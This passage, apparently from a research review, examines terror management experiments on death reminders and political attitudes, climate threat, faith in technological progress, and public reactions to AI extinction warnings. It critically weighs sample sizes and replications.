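The best-known political experiments on the theory took place before the 2004 American election. Landau, Solomon and colleagues (2004), in *Deliver Us From Evil*, tested whether thinking about death increased support for President George W. Bush. They reasoned that people trust a leader who seems able to keep them alive and who represents a culture that will outlast them.

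In October 2003, 97 students at Rutgers University wrote about either their own death or watching television. After a mood checklist and a short literary passage, they read a paragraph that praised Bush for removing Saddam Hussein and for protecting the country since the attacks of September 11, 2001, and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The television group averaged 2.09 and the death group 4.16, a difference of about 2.2 standard deviations (*d*). The average student in the death group agreed more than about 99% of the television group did.

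A similar experiment with 74 students in February 2004 had the control group write about an upcoming exam instead of television, and added a group who wrote about September 11. Writing about the attacks raised support for Bush about as much as writing about death did. Neither task made students describe themselves as more conservative.

In May 2004 the researchers approached 157 students in the cafeteria of Brooklyn College. Students wrote about death or intense pain, then directly rated either Bush or his opponent, John Kerry, and said how likely they were to vote for him. Those who had written about pain clearly preferred Kerry, while those who had written about death preferred Bush. The death reminder lowered ratings of Kerry, so it did not simply make students rate politicians more favorably.

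Landau and colleagues also tested whether reminders of the September 11 attacks brought death to mind. About a month after the attacks, they flashed "911", "WTC" or a local telephone code to 46 students for less than a thirtieth of a second, too briefly to notice. Students shown "911" or "WTC" turned about 0.7 more word fragments into death-related words, on average, than those shown the telephone code. This increase was about four times the one Rife's laboratories found after students had written about death. The recency of the attacks and the small sample may each explain part of the difference.

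The large replications did not test the Bush effect directly, but they found so little worldview defense that the size of the Bush effect is hard to believe. Figures reported by Landau and colleagues give another reason for doubt. Bush's approval rating rose from around 50% before September 11 to between 88% and 90% two days after the attacks. If opinions follow a bell curve, that is a shift of about 1.2 or 1.3 standard deviations. Two questions about death would then have changed the Rutgers students' opinions more than the attacks changed the country's.

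The difference at Rutgers is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Either the reminder had an enormous effect on those students at that time, or some unnoticed problem with the procedure or analysis produced the result. A small replication could settle this, because about five people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large (*d* = 2.2). But nobody can recreate the America of 2004, and a defender of the theory could attribute a failed replication to the lack of a leader like Bush.

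The evidence that people rally to leaders in a crisis is better. Landau and colleagues cite Gallup figures showing that Franklin Roosevelt's approval rose by 12 points after Pearl Harbor, John Kennedy's by 13 after the Cuban missile crisis, and George H. W. Bush's by 18 after the Gulf War began. These figures do not show why approval rose, since a common enemy can unite a group whether or not anyone thinks about death. Landau and colleagues rejected this explanation for their own results, partly because none of the students who wrote about death mentioned terrorism or war. That argument is reasonable for their experiments, but it does not apply to real crises, where people face both an enemy and the possibility of dying.

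### Martyrdom attacks and military force

Pyszczynski, Abdollahi, Solomon and Greenberg asked whether a reminder of death would make people on both sides of a conflict more willing to kill. According to *Thoughts of Death Increase Support for Extreme Actions*, a 2006 press release from the University of Colorado at Colorado Springs, 40 Iranian undergraduates considered two statements, supposedly by fellow students, one supporting martyrdom attacks on American targets and one opposing them. Students normally preferred the opponent of the attacks, but those who had answered questions about their own death preferred the supporter and were more willing to consider joining the cause.

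In the American half of the research, 127 Rutgers students thought about death, September 11 or dental pain, then gave their views on extreme military measures, including pre-emptive strikes and the use of nuclear and chemical weapons. Support was low among students who had thought about dental pain and higher among those who had thought about death or September 11, especially conservatives.

Like the Bush experiments, these came from the theory's founders and their collaborators, and the large replications did not repeat them. The Iranian sample was so small that, if the researchers divided it evenly into two groups, they could reliably detect only a *d* of about 0.9 or more. Going by the earlier estimates of statistical power, a repeat of the study with the same sample size would probably not produce a significant result.

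A later experiment found part of the same pattern. In *Death Reminders Increase Agreement With Extremist Views but Not Violent Extremist Action*, Iqbal, O'Brien and colleagues (2016) asked Indonesian students in Australia to rate statements they believed another Indonesian Muslim had written. Being reminded of death made Muslim students agree more with extremist views but did not increase their support for violent action. Agreeing with a fellow believer is much closer to ordinary worldview defense than volunteering for an attack is.

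The reaction may also depend on how the enemy behaves. In *Vulnerability and vigilance* (2009), Israelis who had thought about death read about Iranian leaders whose rhetoric was escalating or calming down. The researchers concluded that the death reminder's effect on support for violence depended on what people believed about the enemy's intentions and how aware they were of the threat.

The group that people defend need not be a nation. In *Sympathy for the Devil*, Greenberg, Schimel and colleagues (2001) asked 43 students at the University of Arizona to judge the writer of an essay about racial pride. White students rated a white writer's racism at 7.56 out of 9 after writing about dental pain, and at 4.90 after writing about death. Each condition had only 9 to 12 people, so the result is fragile. If it is real, a reminder of death can increase sympathy for a group loyalty that most of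 the culture condemns.

### Climate change and support for war

Climate change is a closer match for human extinction than terrorism is, because it threatens every country and has no obvious enemy. In research published in 2012, Pyszczynski and several colleagues tested their idea that such a threat might lead people to see their enemies as fellow human beings. The Pacific Standard magazine article *Accepting a Warming Planet Could Cool Urge To Go To War* describes two of their three experiments.

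In one experiment, 56 American students gave their views on a possible war with Iran. Those who had thought about their own death supported war more than the others, but the difference disappeared among students who had also imagined the effects of climate change on the world. The experiment needed at least three groups, so each probably had fewer than 20 people. The finding also depends on the reminder of death having increased support for war, which the failed replications make doubtful.

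The other experiment took place in January 2009, while Israel was invading Gaza, with 100 Muslim students who were Palestinian citizens of Israel. They rated statements about living in peace with Israeli Jews, then answered 11 questions about whether all people share a human bond. Thinking about death and climate change increased support for peaceful coexistence among students who believed strongly in common humanity. It reduced support slightly among those with a weak belief, a decrease the researchers called marginal.

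This is some of the only evidence on identification with humanity, which the extinction experiments did not test. It shows only that people who have a sense of common humanity may respond to a shared threat more peacefully, not that the threat creates that sense. Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the students answered the questions about humanity last. Thinking about death and climate change may have changed their answers. If so, the researchers sorted people partly by the effect they were trying to explain.

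### Climate change and authoritarian attitudes

Immo Fritsche and colleagues reported the opposite reaction, also in 2012. German and British students who were told about the dangers of climate change became more authoritarian and more hostile to groups such as drug dealers and violent offenders. Other researchers later found that climate threats increased racism, conformity and preference for one's own group. Fritsche attributes this to helplessness rather than fear of death. He argues that when a threat is too large for any individual to control, people regain a sense of control by acting as members of a group.

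Shanaah, Fritsche and Osmundsen (2024), in *The Effect of Climate Change Threat on Public Attitudes*, tried to repeat Fritsche's 2012 result in three preregistered experiments with 616, 587 and 535 white British participants. The 2012 study had found a large effect with only 55 participants.

The threat group read 18 facts about what climate change would do to Britain, such as more deaths from heat and failing crops, and said whether they already knew each one. The control group did the same with neutral facts about the country, such as the length of its longest river. Participants then filled in a mood checklist and answered some questions about sleep as a delay. Finally, they rated various groups from 1 to 10 and said whether Britain should give asylum to several kinds of refugee, including people fleeing rising seas.

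The climate facts raised negative mood by 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations but did not make the average participant more hostile to any group. In the first experiment, the threat group rated dangerous groups 2.37 on average and the control group rated them 2.38. Ratings of Muslims and Pakistanis, whom Shanaah and colleagues expected to attract the most hostility, were 6.03 and 5.96. The other two experiments also found no average effect on attitudes toward any minority, climate refugees or dangerous groups. Together, the three experiments had 1,738 participants, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.13.

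Both groups rated drug dealers and terrorists so low that the ratings had little room to fall, which may have hidden an effect on ratings of dangerous groups. This explanation does not work for Muslims and Pakistanis, whose ratings were near the middle of the scale.

The researchers did find that participants who doubted Britain could do much about climate change rated Muslims and Pakistanis lower after reading the climate facts. In the first experiment, this was clear only for people who scored 2.7 or less out of 7 on confidence in Britain, while people who scored 5.9 or more rated the two minorities higher. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly one participant in twenty was in the range where ratings fell and one in five in the range where they rose. In the second experiment, which measured confidence better, perhaps one in six was in the range where ratings fell.

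The same pattern appeared in all three experiments, which makes it more credible. But it was small each time, and the p-values (.029, .024 and .045) were all fairly close to the threshold for significance. The researchers also departed from their preregistered plans by focusing on Muslims and Pakistanis. The plan for the third experiment mentioned Muslims and Arabs, and confidence in the country made no significant difference to how people rated Arabs. For climate refugees, the pattern was significant only in the first experiment.

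### Do reminders of death make people deny a shared danger?

A reader might protect her worldview by denying the danger instead of blaming foreigners. *The impact of death priming on climate change denial* (Gerber and Anaki, 2024) recruited 219 American Democrats and Republicans through Mechanical Turk. Participants answered 15 true-or-false questions about either dying or pain. They then rated statements that denied climate change or the human role in it on a scale from 1 to 6, either immediately or after five minutes on a word puzzle.

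Without the delay, people who had answered questions about death denied climate change less than the pain group did (3.37 against 3.69, *p* = .033). The dual-process model might suggest more denial at this stage, but these participants had thought about death in general rather than read a forecast, so they had no new claim to reject.

After the delay, Republicans in the death group scored 4.01 and those in the pain group 3.41, which would fit worldview defense. This evidence is much weaker, because Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly in their response to the reminder (*p* = .359). Gerber and Anaki report that the Republican pattern became significant only when they adjusted for how politically active people were. They had asked about activity after the reminder of death, so the reminder could have influenced the answers. Their report also conflicts with their table of averages,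 where the figures imply a significant result without any adjustment. They treat the finding as a reason for larger studies.

In a conference poster, *The Existential Threat of Climate Change*, King and Williamson (2024) reported that reminders of death and of climate change both reduced support for protecting the environment and increased hostility to other groups among 273 college-age participants. This conflicts with the much larger British experiments, and a poster gives little detail for judging the difference.

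Theorists have allowed for all of these outcomes. In a 2019 review, *Terror Management Theory and mortality awareness*, Wolfe and Tubi argued that defenses against thoughts of death may both limit and advance climate action. Their reading of the theory is fair, but it is consistent with almost any result.

### When does a shared threat unite people across borders?

Researchers outside terror management theory also disagree about the answer. In *Public Preferences for Intergroup Assistance in Conflicts Facing Joint External Threats*, Harsgor and Yakter studied Israelis and Palestinians during the pandemic. They found support in earlier work for expecting a danger shared by enemies to increase cooperation, increase hostility or make no difference.

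In the climate experiments, belief in common humanity separated the Palestinian students who became more peaceful from those who did not. A shared threat may therefore strengthen people's existing loyalty to humanity without creating it in those who lack it. This fits the theory's claim that people turn to their existing values, and it suggests that campaigners are unlikely to change committed nationalists by telling them that everyone is in danger.

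In Britain, whether people reacted with tolerance or hostility depended partly on their confidence in the nation's ability to deal with climate change. Confidence in the world's ability made no significant difference in the first experiment. Shanaah and colleagues think people who feel helpless both as individuals and as a nation may turn on minorities to show their group's strength. The effect of confidence was small, but it implies that a warning that presents disaster as unavoidable could cause more hostility than one that describes what a government can do.

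The experiments' results may differ partly because researchers described the danger differently. Pyszczynski's American students imagined what climate change would do to the world, while the British participants read about British crops, deaths and coastlines. Shanaah and colleagues acknowledge that their materials may have made people think of themselves as British. This explanation remains a guess because no experiment here compared national and global descriptions of the same danger.

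An identifiable enemy probably matters more than any of these. People who wrote about September 11 were thinking of an attack, and their support shifted toward a president who promised to defeat the attackers. Climate change involves no such enemy. But the theory's founders ran the terrorism experiments, which had small samples, while an independent team ran the largest climate experiments, so the difference in results may be due as much to the quality of the evidence as to the kind of threat.

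### From nationalism to an AI race

These experiments measured opinions of leaders, wars, minorities and climate science. None measured support for an AI race after a reminder of death, so any conclusion about AI is an extrapolation.

The climate experiments apply only partly to AI. Countries want the income from fossil fuels, but no government wants global warming, and warming the planet first would give a country no power over its rivals. Governments do want AI, a dangerous technology, for wealth and military strength. A reader who imagines machines that nobody can control faces a threat like climate change. If she imagines a hostile state getting those machines first, she is closer to the students who thought about September 11, and a race may look to her like self-defense. A warning about AI could prompt either thought, depending on whether it mentions a rival and what she already thinks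 of that rival.

Nuclear weapons are a closer match to AI, because rival states wanted them even though they threatened everyone. Thinking about death made some of the Rutgers students more willing to support using such weapons, which resembles the embrace of dangerous technology that Lifton described during the Cold War. But the students were judging an attack on other countries with weapons that already existed. Someone deciding whether her country should build more powerful AI has to consider that the technology might kill her too.

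Nationalism does not always increase support for an AI race, and its effect may depend largely on who is in power. The Bush experiments concerned trust in one leader, and people who rally to a leader presumably become more willing to accept that leader's policies. The same reaction could increase support for precaution if the president favored a slowdown, but would increase support for a race if the president presented AI as a contest with another country.

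Even if nationalism did increase support for an AI race, the effect of a death reminder on that support would probably be tiny. Suppose an extinction warning increased nationalism by a *d* of 0.1, roughly the size that remained after Schimmack's corrections, and nationalism and support for a race were correlated at 0.3. If the warning affected support only through nationalism, it would increase support by a *d* of about 0.03. The average reader of the warning would then favor a race more than about 51% of people who had not seen it, and an experimenter would need more than 17,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

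A warning could increase support for an AI race without making people fear death. Someone who learns that AI may be powerful enough to end humanity also learns that it may be powerful enough to decide a war, and may reasonably worry about who will control it. An experimenter who found that extinction warnings increased support for a race would have to rule out this explanation before taking the result as evidence for terror management theory.

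## Is techno-optimism a defense against the fear of death?

Techno-optimism may be a defense against the fear of death for some people, but the evidence is limited. A few experiments, mostly small, have found that reminders of death strengthen belief in human progress or in science. When Dutch psychologists measured belief in technological and moral progress separately, a reminder of death strengthened only the belief in moral progress. None of these experiments asked about AI.

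Techno-optimism could ease the fear of death by offering symbolic immortality, since someone who believes in progress can see her life as part of something that will keep improving after she dies. The political philosopher John Gray thinks belief in progress has largely replaced religion in modern secular cultures, with a better future on earth in place of salvation. Techno-optimism can also include hope for a more literal immortality. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, hope to eliminate aging, and some advocates of AI expect it to speed up the medical research that would do so. If such beliefs ease the fear of death, a reminder of death should make people hold them more firmly, and an attack on them should bring death to mind.

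### Belief in progress

Rutjens, van der Pligt and van Harreveld tested both implications in *Things will get better* (2009). Pacific Standard's *Fearing Death?* describes the first of their three experiments. Thirty-three women wrote about either death or dental pain and, after several other tasks, read an essay that called human progress an illusion. Those who had written about death agreed with the essay less. In the second experiment, reading the same essay made thoughts of death come to mind more easily. In the third, the researchers strengthened some participants' belief in progress. After a reminder of death, thoughts of death came to mind less easily for these participants, and they reacted less defensively to an essay that attacked their worldview.

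The first experiment had about 16 women in each group, so only a difference of at least 0.7 standard deviations could be significant. This makes publication bias a particular worry. The essay also attacked progress in general, so participants may have been defending their faith in either technological or moral progress.

In his doctoral thesis, *Start making sense*, Rutjens (2012) tried to separate technological progress from moral progress. He argued that technology gives people more power, including nuclear and chemical weapons, but does not make them kinder or wiser. He therefore predicted that only moral progress would give history enough meaning to ease the fear of death.

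In his first experiment, 85 students read an essay attacking moral progress, technological progress or, as a control, the Dutch Railways. They then completed word fragments, 11 of which could become words about death. Students who read the attack on moral progress made 5.72 death-related words on average. Those who read the attack on technological progress made 4.68, only slightly more than the control group's 4.54.

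This result is fragile. The overall comparison of the three groups just missed significance (*p* = .064), and so did the comparison between the two kinds of progress (*p* = .059). The effect of the moral essay is also suspiciously large. It raised the share of fragments completed with death-related words by about 11 percentage points, while writing about one's own death raised it by about 3 points in Rife's 22 laboratories.

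The second experiment was larger, with 276 people chosen to represent the Dutch population. After writing about death or dental pain and filling in a mood checklist, they used a slider from −10 (decline) to +10 (progress) to rate what they expected of the next decade, once for morality and once for technology. Among the least religious participants, writing about death raised expected moral progress by about 2 points. It had no significant effect among the more religious, and none on expectations of technological progress in either group. *A march to a better world?* (2016), a journal article that Pyszczynski co-wrote, reports the same pattern, but it appears to describe the same research and so is not a separate confirmation.

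Rutjens thinks people treat technological progress as a fact that requires no faith. More than 92% of his participants expected technology to advance, whether or not they had written about death. But the average ratings were all below 7 out of 10, so they had room to rise. A sample of this size, however, could have missed an effect smaller than about a third of a standard deviation.

The slider was also a poor measure of techno-optimism because it recorded whether people expected technology to advance, not whether they thought this would do any good. Someone who fears extinction from AI also expects technology to advance. When Rutjens asked participants what moral progress meant to them, many mentioned tolerance, cooperation and less selfishness. A techno-optimist who expects AI to bring a fairer and more peaceful world may therefore hold a belief closer to the one the reminder strengthened.

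Feeling powerless, as well as fearing death, could strengthen faith in progress. In *Yes we can*, Rutjens, van Harreveld and van der Pligt (2010) treated that faith as a way to make up for a lack of personal control, and reported that people who felt little control believed more strongly in both moral and technological progress. An extinction warning describes machines that nobody can control, so it could increase techno-optimism just by making people feel helpless. Fritsche explains authoritarian reactions to climate change in a similar way.

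### Belief in science

Farias, Newheiser and colleagues (2013), in *Scientific faith*, studied the related belief that science is the best or only way to understand the world. They wrote a ten-item scale, scored from 1 to 6, with statements such as "All the tasks human beings face are soluble by science." That item is close to techno-optimism, but most of the others are about knowledge rather than the future.

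The researchers first compared 52 rowers who were about to race with 48 who were training. The rowers about to race felt more stress and scored higher on belief in science (4.03 against 3.54). But the researchers did not assign rowers at random, and they acknowledged that competitors might have been thinking about their scientific training methods.

The second experiment used the standard procedure with 60 staff and students at two British universities, most of them not religious. Those who wrote about death scored 3.94 on belief in science, and those who wrote about dental pain scored 3.41 (*p* = .024, *d* of about 0.6, 95% interval roughly 0.1 to 1.1). Farias and colleagues also measured scientific determinism, the belief that genes and environment decide how people behave, which did not differ significantly between the groups. A test that combined both outcomes was not significant (*p*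 = .069).

Farias and colleagues cautioned against equating belief in science with belief in progress, since a person can trust science and still be deeply pessimistic about the future. The distinction matters for AI because many who warn of extinction are scientists, so a reader who trusts science more after thinking about death might take their warning more seriously.

The closest large follow-up is Zarzeczna and Preston's *Meaning in Science as a Response to Existential Threat* (2025). They recruited 798 nonreligious people in Britain and the United States, and a journal accepted their plan in advance. They excluded 101 people, mostly because they had guessed the study's purpose, which left 697, enough to detect a *d* of about 0.2. Writing about death did not increase "spirituality of science", the sense of meaning, connection and awe that people get from scientific ideas, and the researchers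 found moderate evidence for no effect using a Bayes factor. This was not an exact replication, because they measured belief in science only to see whether it changed the effect of writing about death.

Zarzeczna and Preston also found that only 35% of participants expressed anxiety about death in what they wrote, and 29% said outright that they were not afraid of it. Perhaps many secular people have little terror to manage, although the theory's founders would answer that the fear works outside awareness. Zarzeczna and Preston also cite a 2019 study by Farias and Newheiser, in which affirming a belief in science did not protect scientists from stress. That result gives some reason to doubt that people turn to the belief for comfort.

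Reminders of death can also turn people against a scientific theory. *Death and Science* (Tracy, Hart and Martens, 2011) found that such reminders made people more favorable to intelligent design, the claim that a designer shaped living things, or less favorable to evolution. The effect held regardless of religion or education, but it reversed among natural-science students and among people whom the researchers had taught that a worldview without the supernatural can give life meaning. If these results are sound, only people who already find meaning in science or technology would turn to them after an extinction warning.

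### The promise of a longer life

A person who expects medicine to abolish aging has less reason to fear death, so she should have less need to defend her worldview. Vail, Soenke and colleagues (2020) tested this with 360 atheists in *Natural, But Not Supernatural, Literal Immortality Affirmation Attenuates Mortality Salience Effects*. Some read material affirming an afterlife, others read about medicine that could extend life indefinitely, and some in each group received a reminder of death. The reminder increased worldview defense among those who read about an afterlife but not among those who read about life extension.

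This is the closest experimental evidence that a technological promise can serve the same function as a religious one. It suggests that the promise can calm people, but it does not show that thinking about death makes them believe it. The sample was small, with about 90 people in each of four groups, so the researchers could reliably detect a difference between the death reminder's two effects only if it was at least about 0.6 standard deviations. Most large replications also found no worldview defense for such a promise to remove.

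### Self-esteem and optimism about AI

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism* asked about AI directly, in an online survey of 402 Americans in June 2023 (Hedrih 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Half of the participants first talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People with higher self-esteem and more confidence in their social skills viewed AI more favorably, as did agreeable people and those familiar with technology. Lonely and neurotic people viewed it less favorably.

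Nobody in the survey received a reminder of death, so the results cannot show that fear of death affects optimism about AI, or that this optimism helps to control the fear by supporting self-esteem. Optimism and self-esteem may go together for other reasons. Cheerful people may expect good things from AI as they do from everything else. A software developer may have high self-esteem because her career is going well, and like AI because she understands it.

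The direction of the correlation does not clearly support the theory either. If techno-optimism is a defense, people with low self-esteem should need it most, because they have less protection against the fear of death. A defender could reply that techno-optimists draw their self-esteem from belonging to a culture that is moving forward, but then the theory would fit either a positive or a negative correlation.

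Defensive optimism is hard to measure. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence*, a study of 543 people in several countries, used a scale meant to identify people who are too optimistic about AI because they neglect its dangers. Participants' scores overlapped strongly with simple ratings of how positive or negative they felt about AI, so the scale may mostly measure whether people like AI.

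Lack of information could also produce optimism. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The experts who worried least about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such ideas. This too is a correlation, and the optimism could explain the unfamiliarity, since experts who see no danger have little reason to read about it.

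### Explaining away the other side

Optimists also explain pessimism by its motives. A forum post, *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, attributes extreme predictions of AI doom to paranoia, obsessive fear and a habit of imagining the worst. Scholars of religion have compared stories of an AI apocalypse with the early Christian hope that God would destroy the old world and create a perfect one, with AI or evolution in the place of God. Another explanation is that people who owe their status to their intelligence dread a machine that is more intelligent. Terror management theory could add that believing you are helping to save humanity gives you a heroic part to play.

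Optimists and pessimists about AI could both use the correlations in Guingrich and Graziano's survey against each other. A pessimist could say that optimists are protecting their self-esteem, and an optimist could say that worry about AI is a symptom of loneliness and neuroticism.

Neither accusation bears on whether AI is dangerous. A nervous passenger may believe that flying is safe because the belief calms her, and still be right. A man with an obsessive fear of fire may live in a house with faulty wiring. Farias accepted this about his own results. He told the University of Oxford in *'Belief in science' increases in stressful situations* that belief in science "says nothing of the legitimacy of science itself".

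Motives affect how much weight an opinion deserves when it comes without reasons. If reminders of death made people more hopeful about AI regardless of the evidence, the number of optimists would be a less reliable guide to the danger. The same would be true of the number of pessimists if their forecasts came from anxiety. When people give reasons, others can check them without knowing why anyone found them persuasive.

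Techno-optimists usually give reasons for their views in public debate. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and had human coders check a sample. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks lasting control is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about things like how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them.

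The evidence is too weak to call techno-optimism in general a terror management response. Even without a reminder of death, most of Rutjens's participants expected technology to advance, and the reminder did not measurably raise their expectations. It is more plausible that nonreligious people who already rely on technology for their hope of a lasting future hold that hope more firmly when they think about death. The experiments have hardly tested this narrower claim, because they sampled students, atheists and the general public, not people who expect AI to end aging.

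## How do people respond to AI extinction messages in experiments?

On average, people become more worried about AI, and in the few experiments that measured support for regulation or a pause, that support rose too. None of the available experiments found that an AI extinction message reduced support for precaution. But none reported measuring death thoughts or worldview defense, so they cannot show whether the fear of death affected the results.

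### Headlines about extinction

The largest test, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three preregistered online experiments that tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

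The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the standard deviation was a little over one point, as it often is on such scales, the effect size (*d*) was between 0.2 and 0.3. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rating rose by 0.31, but this rise was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. People rated those harms as more likely than a catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

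This is some evidence against the simplest kind of denial, because a reader who protected herself by dismissing the warning as nonsense would have rated AI as less capable. But she could also accept that AI is capable of killing everyone and tell herself that it will not happen soon. The second and third experiments would reveal that kind of denial, since they asked how likely various outcomes were within ten years. In the main text, however, Hoes and Gilardi report regression results for how the extinction headlines affected AI's perceived capability to cause a catastrophe, but not for how they affected the perceived likelihood of one.

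The experiments' closest measures of precaution were questions about a petition for responsible AI development and about support for AI governance. The main text does not report the effects on these measures, although the researchers have published their data. None of the 19 outcomes measured death thoughts or worldview defense. A review article, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), says that the study leaves open how extinction narratives affect institutions, for example through research funding or regulators' attention.

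*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* reports a much smaller experiment, which used an article about a technology that may suggest the threat by itself. In it, 170 Americans read a short article about either social platforms where AI agents talk to one another with little human involvement, such as the newly opened Moltbook, or uses of AI that serve people. Those who read about the platforms saw AI as more of an existential threat and felt more anxious about it. Heavy users of AI tools accounted for most of the effect, although they should have been the quickest to dismiss the threat if people defended AI because they valued it. But heavy users may know more about what AI agents can do, and frequent users are not necessarily techno-optimists. With about 85 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.43 or larger, and comparing heavy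 users with light ones requires a still larger sample. The experiment did not test support for any policy.

### Fear, regulation and a pause

The most direct evidence on precaution comes from a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing fast and could lead to catastrophe if people misused or lost control of it. One described only the dangers, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

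The fearful article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. On a seven-point scale of existential risk, 9% of readers of the fearful article chose the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest rating.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the three articles did not differ significantly. Support for a six-month pause on some AI development rose most after the fearful article. People who reported more fear were more likely to support the pause, and people who reported more hope were less likely to.

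The fearful article produced the most support for a pause and raised support for regulation above the control group's level, which is evidence against the idea that frightening people about AI mainly makes them look away. But researchers can't randomly assign people to feel afraid, so the link between fear and support for a pause may run partly the other way, with people who already wanted a pause finding the article more frightening. There was only one article of each kind, so some other difference between the texts could have affected the results. The student also warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

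Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, and this weakened its effect. Their doubt could be a proximal defense, but a careful reader might also distrust an article that mentions only dangers. The student did not report a measure of death-thought accessibility, which might have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

Shorter messages seem to have less effect. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues reported an experiment in which some people saw an image with a single sentence saying that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of those who read a negative sentence of this kind, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no such message.

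### Before and after a warning

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 Americans for their views on AI before and after they read excerpts from three published articles about its catastrophic risks. This was mainly to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, since the main experiment tested the wording of neutral articles. After the warning, participants had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether they worried more about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to extinction. The researchers used different items for that question before and after the reading, which would make a small change harder to detect.

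Hou and colleagues did not ask about policy, so their results don't show whether losing confidence in safety testing leads people toward precaution or away from it. One reader may conclude that companies should stop building what they cannot test, and another that rules requiring testing are pointless.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 comes closer to what campaigners do. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk, then answered a moderator's counterarguments and the audience's questions for about 50 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent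 disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

The participants had chosen to attend a lecture on human extinction, so they probably weren't the people who most avoid the subject. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 did not complete the second. If some of them stopped because they found the message unbearable or absurd, the results leave out the reaction that terror management theory would predict. The study also had no control group. One of the two researchers gave the lecture, so participants may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey.

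### The case against extinction messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tell campaigners not to use extinction messages, and their main example is the title of Soares's book. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand stronger regulation of AI. They argue that years of prominent extinction warnings have failed to produce a mass movement because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to dangers they cannot relate to their own lives.

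Their first reason comes from terror management theory. They argue that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" sets off defenses that lead most people to dismiss it. In a footnote, they suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with a warning of extinction, and that people already worried about AI are unusual in that they can.

Their account conflates proximal and distal defenses, although only proximal defenses lead people directly to ignore the message. They also cite the 1989 paper by Rosenblatt and colleagues for the claim that people minimize, avoid or reject information about death. But the judges and students in that paper had no warning to reject, so their decisions do not show whether people avoid messages about death.

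Trippenbach and colleagues report that few people search online for "AI extinction" and that AI ranks low when people are asked which problems matter most. But in the polls they cite, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. That share has held steady, which is hard to reconcile with widespread denial. People also rank war and climate change above AI, even though both bring death to mind.

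Trippenbach and colleagues' most striking evidence counts against fear of death as the reason people turn away from warnings about AI. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, including that of the teenager Adam Raine. If reminders of death drove people away, these stories should have done so too. A defender of the theory could answer that reading about a stranger's death is different from being told that you will die. But Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, worked as a warning because audiences could relate it to Hiroshima and to their own memories of the Second World War. If that is right, people can face a message about mass death when it feels close to their experience, and avoidance of death explains little about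 how they respond.

### What the message test measured

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans recruited through online panels. Three messages covered each of six themes, which were jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the participant chose the most and the least compelling, so each participant saw each message about three times. In this method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), a message's score rises when people pick it as the most compelling and falls when they pick it as the least compelling.

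Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, which is less uniform than the abstract's claim that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

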